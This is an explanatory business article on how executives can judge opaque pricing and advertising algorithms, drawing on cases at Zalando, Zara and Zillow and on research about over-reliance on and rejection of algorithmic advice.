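# How executives can judge pricing and marketing algorithms they cannot inspect

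## What these systems do and what executives cannot see

Many companies let software set their prices and run much of their marketing. A retailer's program calculates each week how far to mark down a pair of boots. An advertising platform such as Google or Meta selects who sees a shop's advertisement and how much the shop bids for each view. Such software is a profit-seeking algorithm, which means it chooses prices, discounts, offers or advertisements to maximise a stated measure of profit, or a stand-in for profit such as revenue. Its objective is the quantity it maximises over a stated period. The executive who answers for the results often cannot tell why the software produced a given output, a condition called opacity.

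The OECD background note *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports that a growing number of firms in sectors such as travel, entertainment, retail and platform-based services have adopted algorithmic pricing over the past decade. The software typically forecasts demand from data on prices, sales volumes, stock and customers' responsiveness, compares how different prices would be likely to affect a business goal, and applies the best price immediately or almost immediately.

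### Five kinds of system

The simplest systems follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as matching the cheapest competitor but never going below cost plus 10 percent, or taking 20 percent off any coat still in stock in February. The software does not calculate profit, so how profitable the rules are depends on how well their author guessed, but anyone can check them. A short set of rules is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read and apply its full decision rule. A few hundred interacting rules do not meet that definition.

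Forecast-then-optimise systems use one program to predict how much the firm would sell at each possible price and another to pick the price with the best predicted result. Suppose a pair of shoes has a list price of €100 and costs €40 to supply, and the forecast for next week is 10 pairs at full price, 18 at 20 percent off and 25 at 40 percent off. The predicted profits are €600, €720 and €500, so the optimiser selects the 20 percent discount. The arithmetic in the second step is easy to check, but the choice depends on the three sales forecasts. The firm can compare only one of them with actual sales, because the shoes can have only one price at a time.

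Other systems learn by trial and error, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning. The software tries a price, records the profit, and shifts over time towards the prices that earned the most. To learn, it has to try prices other than its current best estimate, so an odd price may be a test rather than a fault or a price the software has found to be profitable. The OECD note cites a 2021 study by Japan's competition regulator that makes much the same distinction between automatic updating tools, machine learning that predicts demand, and reinforcement learning that maximises profit.

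Automated advertising tools differ from all of these because the advertising platform runs them. The advertiser supplies a budget, some pictures and text, and a goal, such as purchases worth four times the spending. The platform's software chooses the audience, the placement and the bid. The advertiser never holds the software or most of the data, and relies on the platform's own reports to learn how the advertising performed. A sale that follows an advertisement might have happened anyway, so the advertiser needs to know the incremental effect, which is the sales or profit that would not have occurred without the system's action.

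A fifth and more recent kind is the agent built on a language model, the text-generating software behind products such as ChatGPT. A firm instructs it in ordinary words and connects it to other programs, so that it can look up a competitor's price, query the stock database and change the price in the shop without a person approving each step. There is little evidence from practice. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Manchon, 2026), a commentary in the business magazine Fortune co-written with François Candelon and Paul-Louis Andres, describes a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose 8 percent in 21 days, but three months later sales were down 40 percent. The article does not name the firm or show that the prices caused the fall, and it discusses AI agents in general, so the platform's AI may not have used a language model.

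### How common they are

Firms guard their pricing strategies closely, as the Bank of England's *This time it's personal* points out, so every estimate of use is indirect. The Bank surveyed over 1,600 firms in the three months to January 2026. According to Sledge (2026), in the GB News report *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing' as Bank of England warns*, around a third of firms planned to introduce market-responsive pricing tools within 12 months, up from roughly one in five the previous year. The one-third figure measures intentions, and the report does not make clear whether the one in five had planned such tools or were already using them.

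In *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, a letter from the San Francisco Fed (a regional bank of the US central bank), Avaradi, Liu and Zhao (2026) counted job advertisements. Advertised jobs combining pricing with AI skills rose from 0.12 percent of all pricing jobs in 2010 to about 3 percent in 2025, and the growth sped up after 2015. The researchers call the share of about 3 percent modest.

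But hiring is a poor proxy for use. A shop that rents its pricing software from a vendor posts no such job, so it isn't counted. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, which presents companion figures from Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), lists Deloitte as the firm with the most AI pricing jobs. Deloitte is a consultancy and presumably sells much of that work to others. Adams and colleagues also find that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing, and they attribute faster growth and higher profits afterwards to adoption. Since the adopters were already stronger firms, some of that growth might have happened without the software.

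### One week's prices at Zalando

Zalando, a fashion retailer that sells online in 25 European markets, is a useful case because its staff have published how its pricing works. It manages prices for about 600,000 products at any time, according to *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026). Every product enters the shop at full price. Once the system begins to review it, the product can receive a new discount each week.

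The run starts with a forecast of demand. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes the forecaster as a single Transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. It learns from the whole assortment at once and predicts sales for each of the next 26 weeks. Its inputs include past sales, past discounts, stock, brand, product group and list price. When a size sells out, nobody can observe how many customers wanted it, so the team fills that gap in the sales history with an estimate based on the usual split between sizes. The designers also constrained the network so that predicted demand can never fall when the discount rises.

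*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster that predicts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discount levels. A shoe sold in ten countries therefore has 150 demand forecasts for next week alone.

An optimiser then combines the forecasts with stock levels and predicted costs and returns, and selects a discount between 0 and 70 percent for each product in each country. It aims to maximise profit, subject to a revenue target. The targets apply to whole countries, so the discounts on different products depend on each other. A boot's discount can change because the country is behind on revenue, even if nothing about the boot has changed. Guardrails, which are fixed limits on what the system may do, narrow the choice further. Zalando's include a maximum week-on-week price change and a maximum discount. Huelden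 and colleagues explain that without guardrails, the optimiser might extrapolate beyond its data or set an extreme price based on an uncertain forecast.

Category managers, each responsible for a slice of the assortment such as men's outdoor sportswear, then see the computed discounts and can override them by proposing others. At Zalando an override can only hold the price or lower it, and the manager proposes the same discount for every country, whereas the software sets each country's separately. A pricing manager approves or rejects the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. This manager checks only whether the overall discount level fits the country's business constraints, not the individual prices. In the period Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides made up about 7 percent of daily prices but 15 percent of revenue, so managers were focusing on products that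 sell.

Sales events such as Black Friday fill around 35 percent of the year, and a weekly forecast is too slow for them, so Birr and colleagues built a separate version that forecasts by the day and computes discounts in minutes. They kept human oversight for financial accountability, so this version only recommends discounts, which a person can accept or change before they take effect. In the weekly run, the computed price stands unless somebody objects.

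Personalised pricing means using data about a person to set that person's price or discount. Zalando does not do this, and everyone in a country sees the same price for the same shoe. A firm that does personalise multiplies the number of prices by the number of customers.

### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) separated three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from how machine-learning algorithms work at the scale where they are useful. The distinction matters to executives because a remedy for one form can leave the others in place.

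Some systems are opaque because the people who know how they work keep it secret. The vendor of a pricing tool may treat its method as a trade secret, or an advertising platform may decline to show how it chose the audience. The firm can address this by changing vendors or by negotiating a contract that obliges the vendor to disclose the system's objective and inputs or to admit an auditor. If neither is possible, the firm can still test the system from outside by keeping a holdout, a randomly chosen group of customers, stores or regions that the system does not affect, and comparing results. The firm can then learn whether the system is profitable without knowing how it works.

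An executive may have access to an algorithm's documentation but lack the expertise to understand it. Training helps somewhat, and a specialist who reports to the executive rather than to the vendor or the development team helps more. But if the vendor discloses nothing, the firm's problem is lack of access, which hiring data scientists to oversee the tool does not fix.

Complexity is still an obstacle even when the method is public and the reader is an expert. Kunz and colleagues, for example, published the architecture of Zalando's forecaster and many of its equations, and a competent engineer can follow them. But the engineer couldn't tell from them why a particular boot got 30 percent off this week, because the forecast comes from learned weights spread over many layers, none of which corresponds to a reason a merchant would recognise.

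Executives also cannot rely on the usual quality scores to judge a pricing system. Birr and colleagues simulated a market in which they knew the true demand, and trained two versions of a forecaster that differed only in the formula for penalising errors. The versions were about equally accurate, with sales errors less than 2 percent apart. But when the optimiser used the first version's forecasts to set prices, predicted revenue was 7 percent above what perfect knowledge of demand would have brought, and actual revenue was 11 percent below it. With the second version, predicted revenue was 8 percent below that benchmark and actual revenue was 9 percent below. An executive who had seen only the accuracy scores would have had no warning of this difference, though its size may not carry over to a real shop because the study simulated only one market.

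When a system is too complex to understand, the firm can choose an interpretable model instead, or it can ask for an after-the-fact explanation of the system's output. Because a separate method produces that explanation, it may be wrong about the system.

Burrell's third form of opacity includes the scale of the data and models, but managers also have too many outputs to look at. Huelden and colleagues put the average Zalando category at approximately 39,000 products. A manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 108 hours, nearly three working weeks, to look once through one country's prices in that category, and the system can update those prices every week. Even an interpretable model with an accurate explanation for every price would not solve this problem. Managers can address it with measures that don't require anyone to read each price, such as guardrails that apply to all prices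 at once, checks on a random sample, and holdouts that measure the average effect.

A single system can have several of these problems at once. A mid-sized retailer has all of them if it rents a neural-network pricing tool for 50,000 products and employs nobody who could read the code.

### The executive's problem

Suppose the system marks the €100 shoes down by 20 percent in the middle of their best season, which surprises the commercial director. If the system's forecast reflects a real shift in demand, 18 pairs will sell and the markdown will earn €720. If the forecast is wrong, only 14 pairs will sell and the markdown will earn €560, less than the €600 the shoes would have earned at full price. The director's screen shows the same 20 percent markdown in both cases.

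After a week, the director will know how many pairs sold at the discount, but will never know how many would have sold without it. If the dashboard shows the forecast, selling 14 pairs against a predicted 18 is a sign of trouble, but a weak one for a single product. Kunz and colleagues report that most of Zalando's articles do not sell at all on most days. With numbers that small, a miss of a few pairs may be chance.

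A manager's surprise at a price is weak evidence of whether the price is right. Firms buy these systems partly in the hope of finding prices their managers would not have thought of, but a faulty stock feed can produce such prices too. Managers can follow the system when it is wrong, which is over-reliance, or reject it when it is right, which is under-reliance. Many firms track adherence, the share of the system's recommendations that people follow, but that figure cannot distinguish between the two errors. A team with 90 percent adherence may have rejected every bad price or accepted all of them.

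Executives face the same difficulty when they judge the people who override the algorithm. Category managers told Huelden and colleagues in interviews that they sometimes distrust the algorithm because they cannot see how it works. A manager who overrides it out of distrust may know something about next season's boots that no database contains, or may be overconfident. In two field experiments at Zalando, some overrides raised profit and others reduced it, though all came from specialists who knew their category well.

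## Recognising blind trust and unjustified rejection

Counting overrides does not show which of them were justified. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. For simplicity, assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision and rejecting a right one always produces a wrong decision. Anna and Ben each reject 20 recommendations, so both have 80 percent adherence. Anna rejects 10 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. She has accepted 70 right ones and corrected 10 wrong ones, so she decides 80 cases correctly. Ben rejects 5 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so he decides 90 cases correctly.

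Anna's work gained the firm nothing. Half of her rejections were justified, which in this example is exactly the break-even point, so the firm ended up with 80 right decisions, the same number as if she had accepted everything. She still did better than chance, because rejecting 20 recommendations at random would on average catch 4 wrong ones and throw out 16 right ones, leaving 68 right decisions.

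Two further rates distinguish her from Ben. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a manager accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that a manager rejects.

| | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones rejected | Right decisions | Adherence | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
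| Anna | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Ben | 5 | 15 | 90 | 80% | 25% | 6.25% |

Real prices can't be divided neatly into right and wrong. A 20 percent discount may be only slightly worse than a 15 percent one, and a manager who rejects a bad price may replace it with a worse one. One mistake on a bestseller can also cost more than fifty on slow sellers, so a firm comparing its managers should weight each error by the profit lost.

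### Losing faith after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on rejection. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how past students had ranked among their classmates, using application data such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

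The model was the better choice, missing by 22 percentiles on average in the forecasts that counted towards the bonus, while the participants missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

The researchers repeated the test with a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made people less willing to use it. Among participants who had seen the model do better, this effect was too weak to distinguish from chance in the first study with this task, but it was clear in a larger repeat with 1,036 people.

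Confidence explains much of the pattern. In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model perform reduced their confidence in it, while seeing a human perform reduced confidence in the human in only one. Even participants who rated the model and the human equally mostly chose the human. People were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. That comparison is less reliable because it draws on separate experiments, but Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, which would include a category manager with a new pricing system.

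The participants were students and online workers who could win a few dollars. They had to choose one forecaster for the whole bonus, but a pricing manager can reject one price and accept the next. She also gets worse feedback, because the participants saw the true answer after every forecast, while she mostly notices conspicuous failures, such as a bestseller that sold out in two days at 40 percent off. If she judges the system by those failures, she may lose confidence in it faster than its average performance warrants.

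Businesses were slow to use forecasting algorithms long before the current systems. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not forecast with algorithms, although those that did made fewer errors. The paper's remedy is to let people adjust the output slightly, which is relevant to deciding who may override an algorithm.

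### Following too readily

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice on numerical questions, including an estimate about a picture, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. They varied whether people believed the advice came from an algorithm or from a person. Lay people followed it more closely when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

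The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the business-school and airline studies, people who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in the human's. Aversion appeared after they had seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another adviser's. Experienced professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. So a firm cannot assume that its most experienced pricing staff will be the best judges of when to overrule the software.

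Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied over-reliance for decades under the name automation bias, the habit of treating a machine's output as a substitute for looking and thinking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated hiring advice, quotes a standard definition that separates two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, for example by approving a 50 percent markdown that the software computed from a faulty stock count. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. If the system proposes no change to a boot's price, for example, a pricing manager may not notice that the boot is selling out.

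Experience only partly protects people from blindly trusting an algorithm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

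The experimenters invented the AI product and chose its error rate, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals, and even less to shops. But the radiologists could see the image and were trained to read it, and many still accepted the wrong answer. A manager reviewing a proposed price has no equivalent of the image, because next week's demand cannot be observed in advance.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. A pricing manager with thousands of products and a system that usually sets sensible prices meets at least two of these conditions. Over-reliance is hard to spot when the computed price stands unless somebody objects, as in Zalando's weekly run, because a manager who did not check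 the price looks the same as one who agreed with it.

Evidence on language models is newer and more limited. In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders described an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia a month ahead. After a first forecast, some discussed the question with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and then everyone forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their predictions were worse than those of the group that had talked to colleagues. This difference could reflect harm from ChatGPT, the benefit of talking to a sceptical colleague, or both. The experiment also covered only one share.

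The advice itself could plausibly push people that way. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast short-term share returns from past ones. The models extended recent trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges of likely outcomes too narrow. An executive who copied such a forecast would repeat both faults. But the study tested models, not executives, and forecasting sales is a different task from forecasting share returns. The clinical review adds that fluent, assured language might strengthen automation bias, but it found no study that tested this directly.

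Blind trust and unjustified rejection are both common, so a firm that only encourages its staff to trust the system will reduce unjustified rejection but increase blind trust. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* makes the same point, citing research on operators of automated machinery, who rely on a system appropriately only when they understand what it can and cannot do.

### Why Zara's managers ignored a tool that worked

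The fullest evidence about pricing managers comes from Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer. Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country decides every week how far to cut prices. In 2008 the company piloted software that recommended prices to maximise clearance revenue, and revenue rose by 5.8 percent. Zara then introduced the tool country by country and left the final decision to the managers. It expected them to follow the recommendations because their pay rose with revenue, but many did not. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines when managers departed from the recommendations, using the company's records of seven sales campaigns.

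Before the tool arrived, managers used a rule of thumb. They divided the remaining stock in a price category by its current weekly sales to estimate when it would run out. If 300 tops remained and 50 sold each week, the stock would last six weeks. If only four weeks of the sale were left, the manager would cut the price. Managers usually aimed to sell at least 90 percent of the stock.

Trying to sell all stock can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 300 tops, of which 200 would sell at €30 and all would sell at €18, and unsold tops are worth nothing. The higher price earns €6,000 and the lower one €5,400, so the shop does better by leaving 100 tops unsold. A tool that maximises revenue will sometimes recommend this, which is uncomfortable for a manager who has spent years trying to clear stock.

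In the winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0 percent of the tool's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 percent in countries where a franchise partner ran them. Franchise managers set a lower price than the tool recommended in 38.5 percent of cases and a higher one in 15.1 percent. Often, the tool recommended no change and the manager marked the category down anyway.

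Slow-moving stock made managers more likely to depart from the recommended price. For each extra week that a category would take to sell out, the probability that an own-store manager deviated rose by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 39.0 percent. The average size of the deviation, measured as a percentage of the recommended price, rose by 1.25 points from 11.6. Franchise managers reacted similarly, with rises of 1.0 point in the probability and 0.9 points in the size. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers gave too much weight to stock. Managers can see stock in the shop but have to calculate or forecast revenue, and the tool's screen still prominently displayed the old stock figures.

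Own-store and franchise managers responded differently to workload. Zara's rules allow managers to merge two price categories, which then share a price for the rest of the sale and need only one decision a week. With each additional category in a product group, own-store managers became 2.6 points more likely to deviate, and their deviations grew by 2.6 points. They seem to have coped with complexity by returning to the old rule and merging categories sooner than the tool advised. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to deviate with each additional category, possibly because they left harder problems to the software. However, this result is statistically weaker, and the size of their deviations did not change significantly.

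The researchers tentatively suggest that own-store managers may have wanted to prove their worth when the work became difficult, because they all worked at headquarters in Spain, where colleagues could compare them. Franchise managers worked separately and had less to prove. Nobody tested this explanation, but the same workload can apparently make one group reject more recommendations and another accept more, so an executive cannot predict from workload alone which error to expect.

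Zara responded in summer 2011 by displaying the measure that the tool was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. A manager who saw a score of, say, 43 out of 100 for a product group could not tell whether that was good. In summer 2012 Zara added the same manager's figure for the same product group and week of the previous year for comparison. Franchise adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from its baseline of 46.4 percent, relative to the own-store countries.

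Managers in own-store countries changed their behaviour little. They had already begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared on the screen, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. Among the franchises, adherence rose by 15.3 points for the 25% of managers who had followed the tool least and fell by 4.7 points for the 25% who had followed it most. Some of that convergence may be due to chance, since people with an unusually low figure in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next.

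Zara changed the screen for every country at once, so no randomly chosen group kept the old version. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to compare against the own-store countries, although managers there had helped design the changes and may also have reacted to them. They call their results on the screen preliminary. They do rule out the explanation that any change would have raised adherence by reminding managers that the tool existed, because the 2011 change did not raise it.

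The study also measured departures from the tool but not the profit each one gained or lost. The evidence that managers were wrong to reject the tool comes from the pilot and the pattern of the rejections, and it is good evidence about the average rejection. Clearance revenue improved as adherence rose between 2010 and 2013, but other things also changed in that time. Some overrides were probably right, as some were at Zalando, and a campaign for 100 percent adherence would have removed those too.

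### How teams come to trust a model

Zara's managers had the result of a pilot, but teams often decide whether to trust a model before anyone has tested it. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) observed how this happens at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DeepNetwork. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the two drew on more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers and executives.

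In one project, data scientists built models to predict which customers of a marketing subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. Only about 30 percent of the customers flagged by the better model went on to cancel, which badly disappointed a business analyst who had hoped for 80 or 90 percent. The data scientists replied that human behaviour is hard to predict, and replaced the yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by risk. They had a point, since the value of a 30 percent hit rate depends on how well the firm would do without the model. If 5 percent of all customers cancel, a sales team that calls flagged customers reaches six times as many who would cancel per call as a team that calls at random.

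That argument did not persuade the analysts. They called the results useful within minutes of seeing a list of the model's most influential factors, because the factors matched what they already watched. One factor they expected was missing from the top ten. The project manager explained that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. He may have been right, but if analysts trust a model because it uses familiar factors and explain away any that are missing, they can accept a bad model as easily as a good one. The analysts then agreed to a pilot, which could give them better evidence.

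In a second project, by contrast, a subsidiary that found car loans for people with poor credit wanted to know which applicants lenders would accept. Business experience suggested that a credit score above 500 made approval very likely, so the data scientist built a neural network to predict which applicants were above that line. It reached 76 percent accuracy, but only after he had deleted every applicant with a score from 476 to 525. Applicants that close to the line are the hardest to classify, so the firm could not expect 76 percent accuracy across all its applicants.

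The business team disliked the figures and could not follow how the model worked. The data scientist said that understanding its decisions was not that important. As a compromise, his director proposed that the team trust the model provisionally and verify it with a pilot. The director was willing to call the project a failure if the pilot went badly, but the team did not trust the model enough even for that. Their doubts about the figures were reasonable, but a pilot would have answered many of them, at least those about whether the model was useful.

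The fieldwork covers one company, and neither model set prices. Still, it suggests that an executive could ask a team that has just accepted or rejected a system what result would have changed their minds. The analysts in the subscription project had no answer to this until they agreed to the pilot.

### Who erred at Zillow

Even after a costly failure, people may disagree about whether the firm trusted its system too much or overruled it. Zillow, an American property website, used software to estimate house prices, and from 2018 it also bought houses, made light repairs and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter.

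Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company made the decision because house prices had proved far less predictable than it expected. On his account, Zillow had relied on forecasts that were not good enough for the business built on them. Press reports at the time, based on employees' accounts, put more of the blame on managers. According to these reports, managers wanted to buy houses faster and raised offers above the values that the normal pricing process produced.

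Both accounts may be partly true, and outsiders cannot divide the loss between them. Zillow could do so for a single house if it had stored the model's original estimate beside the final offer. Suppose the model valued a house at $400,000, managers raised the offer to $420,000 and the house resold for $390,000. Leaving aside repairs and fees, $10,000 of the loss came from the forecast and $20,000 from the decision to pay more. If managers instead raise offers by changing a setting inside the system, every purchase will be recorded as if they had fully followed the algorithm, although people caused the overpayment.

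### Measuring both errors

To calculate Anna's and Ben's error rates, a firm must know which recommendations were right, but it cannot directly observe whether a price was right. It can still estimate the rates, and forecasts are the easiest place to start because the firm can eventually compare them with actual sales.

Psychologists who study advice ask a person for an estimate, give them the advice, and then ask for the estimate again. The "weight on advice" is the change in the person's estimate divided by the difference between the first estimate and the advice. If a manager expects to sell 14 pairs of shoes, the system forecasts 18, and she settles on 17, the weight is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. A firm can measure this for a sample of products by hiding the system's forecast until the manager has written down her own.

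A high weight, like high adherence, is not good in itself. But the firm can now compare three forecasts with what the shop sold: the manager's first forecast, the system's, and her final one. She is relying too little on the system if its forecasts are closer on average and she barely moves towards them, and too much if her first forecasts are closer and she abandons them. All three forecasts have to be for the price the shop later charges, and the sample needs to cover a few hundred products because the sales of any single product depend mostly on chance.

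A firm can measure over-reliance directly by planting errors, as the mammogram experiment did. Managers review 50 recommendations in a practice copy of the system, 10 of which contain a known fault, such as a stock count with an extra zero. The share of faulty recommendations they accept is their over-reliance rate for that kind of fault. The measured rate will probably be too low, because people who know they are being tested check more carefully than they do during busy workdays. The test also covers only faults that someone thought of in advance.

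Under-reliance is harder to measure because the firm never sees what a rejected price would have earned. The most reliable way to find out is to run a field experiment that lets the system's price stand in a random selection of the cases where a manager wanted to override it.

Even without an experiment, a firm can learn from the pattern of overrides. At Zara, managers overrode the tool more often when they had more slow-moving stock, which the tool already took into account. Overriding for that reason gives extra weight to information the tool already uses, but a manager who knows that a competitor is closing its shop next door is adding something new. The firm can tell these cases apart by asking for a one-line reason with each override. A sudden change in a manager's behaviour is also worth checking. If she starts rejecting coat prices the week after the system badly mispriced a boot,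 and she has learned nothing new about coats, she is probably reacting to the mistake with the boot.

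## Finding out what the system is set to maximise

A manager who rejects the system's price may be pursuing a different goal, as Zara's managers were when they tried to clear the stock. Before a firm can count the manager's or the system's errors, it has to know what the system is set to maximise, over what period and under what constraints.

### One product, three prices

Suppose a shop's weekly sales of a product equal 100 minus 4 times the price in euros, so it sells 60 units at €10 and 40 at €15. Each unit costs the shop €5. Revenue is zero at a price of €0 and at €25, where nobody buys. With demand of this kind, revenue peaks halfway between those prices, at €12.50. Profit is zero at €5 and €25, so it also peaks halfway, at €15.

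A third objective includes profit from customers' later purchases. If one buyer in five comes back and brings in €15 of profit, each unit sold today is worth an extra €3 on average. The shop now breaks even at €2, and the best price is halfway between €2 and €25, which is €13.50.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Current profit | Profit including future purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12.50 | 50 | €625 | €375 | €525 |
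| €13.50 | 46 | €621 | €391 | €529 |
| €15.00 | 40 | €600 | €400 | €520 |

Each price is the best by one measure. An executive who looks only at this week's profit will think that €13.50 is too low, although it earns the most once future purchases count. The revenue-maximising price, €12.50, is set without regard to costs, yet in the last column it beats €15, the price that maximises this week's profit. But if future profit were €1 per unit instead of €3, €15 would earn more than €12.50.

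Somebody also has to estimate the €3 of future profit credited to each sale. If customers never come back, charging €13.50 instead of €15 costs the shop €9 a week, about 2 percent of its profit. The loss grows faster than the error in the estimate. A system that credited each sale with €12, four times as much, would charge €9, and if no customers returned, the shop would lose €144 a week compared with charging €15, which is sixteen times the earlier loss.

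An executive cannot infer the objective from the price. A system that maximises current profit while keeping revenue at or above €621 would also choose €13.50, and Zalando's optimiser has a revenue target of this kind. Guardrails can hide the objective completely. If last week's price was €11 and the system may not change it by more than 10 percent, all three objectives lead to €12.10.

The period matters because profit earned after it ends does not count. If the system adds up profit to the end of the quarter, the €3 drops out of the calculation as the quarter closes, and the price rises from €13.50 towards €15 although the product has not changed. The fashion platform described in Fortune would have looked like a success after 21 days but a failure after three months.

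Stand-in measures cause trouble when they rise while profit falls. Suppose a shop tells an advertising platform to bring in purchases worth four times the spending, and the platform delivers €400 of sales for €100 of advertising. On a product where the shop keeps 40 percent of each sale after the cost of the goods, it gains €60 after paying for the advertising. On a product where it keeps 20 percent, it loses €20. The dashboard shows the same success for both. The advertising contributed even less if some of those sales would have happened without it.

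### A one-page specification

An executive can ask the vendor or the development team to answer these questions on a single page:

- What quantity does the system maximise, and what is the formula? "Profit" could mean profit before or after returns, delivery, advertising and the vendor's own fee.
- If the quantity is a stand-in for profit, when would it rise while profit fell?
- Over what period does the system add it up, and how does it value unsold stock and returning customers after that?
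- Does it maximise the result for each product separately, or for a whole category or country?
- Which guardrails and targets apply, and which of them determined this week's prices?
- Does it read competitors' prices, and what does it do when one of them rises or falls?
- How often does it try a price other than its best estimate, and how much profit may it give up to learn?
- How does the vendor earn money from the system, and does it also supply competitors?
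- Who can change any of these settings, and when did somebody last do so?

For the shop above, part of the answer might read: "Maximise weekly profit after returns and delivery, plus €3 per unit for repeat purchases. Finance reviews the €3 every quarter. No price may change by more than 10 percent a week or fall below cost." An answer like this is useful largely because it is specific enough for a commercial director to disagree with.

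The worked example is also an easy way to check the answers. The executive gives the people responsible for the system the demand and the cost, and asks which price it would choose and why. If the data scientist answers €15 and the category manager €12.50, they disagree about what the system is meant to maximise.

### How a vendor's interest can differ from its client's

Economists describe a firm and its vendor as principal and agent. The principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may have other interests, as a car owner does with a mechanic who could bill for unnecessary repairs. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, treat the algorithm itself as an agent of the person who uses it. The algorithm has no interests, but its decisions can depart from what the user wants, either because its designer favoured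 commercial interests over the user's or because it has an unintended bias. Closer supervision helps only up to a point, since a principal who monitored everything would gain little by delegating. Dowding and Taylor would rather improve the conditions in which users compare and choose algorithms.

An advertising platform's conflict of interest is easy to see, because the platform earns what its client spends and so gains from a bigger budget whether or not the client does. A pricing vendor's interest is harder to work out.

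*The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) examines what changes when an algorithm's designer earns money from selling the algorithm instead of the product. In the model, two firms sell similar products, and demand changes too quickly for either to track without software. A single vendor designs the software and sets a flat fee. Each firm then decides whether to buy, and a firm that buys cannot modify the algorithm.

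What a firm will pay for the vendor's software depends on how much more it would earn as a client than as an outsider whose rival has the software. High prices would raise profits if both firms were clients, but they would also make staying outside attractive, because an outsider could undercut a rival committed to those prices. So when demand varies a lot, the vendor leaves the average price at the competitive level and makes prices respond more strongly to demand. This raises the clients' profit without helping an outsider, who cannot see demand moving and can respond only to the rival's average price.

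In Harrington's numerical example, the average price is about 78.6 whether the vendor or the firms design the software. Prices under the vendor's design run from about 54 to 104, a range roughly three-quarters wider than the firms would choose. Customers lose from the larger swings, and the vendor's clients earn more before they pay the fee.

In the model, if the vendor can set a different fee for each market and adoption has no other cost, the vendor's best fee equals the client's entire gain. With the numbers above, each firm earns about 4,702 without software and about 83 more with it, and the vendor takes the 83. The client's dashboard would correctly show a higher profit from better pricing, but after the fee the client would be no better off. Real vendors have competitors, which should let clients keep more. When demand is steady, the vendor in the model instead sells to only one of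 the firms and builds a higher average price into the software, which leads the rival to raise its own price.

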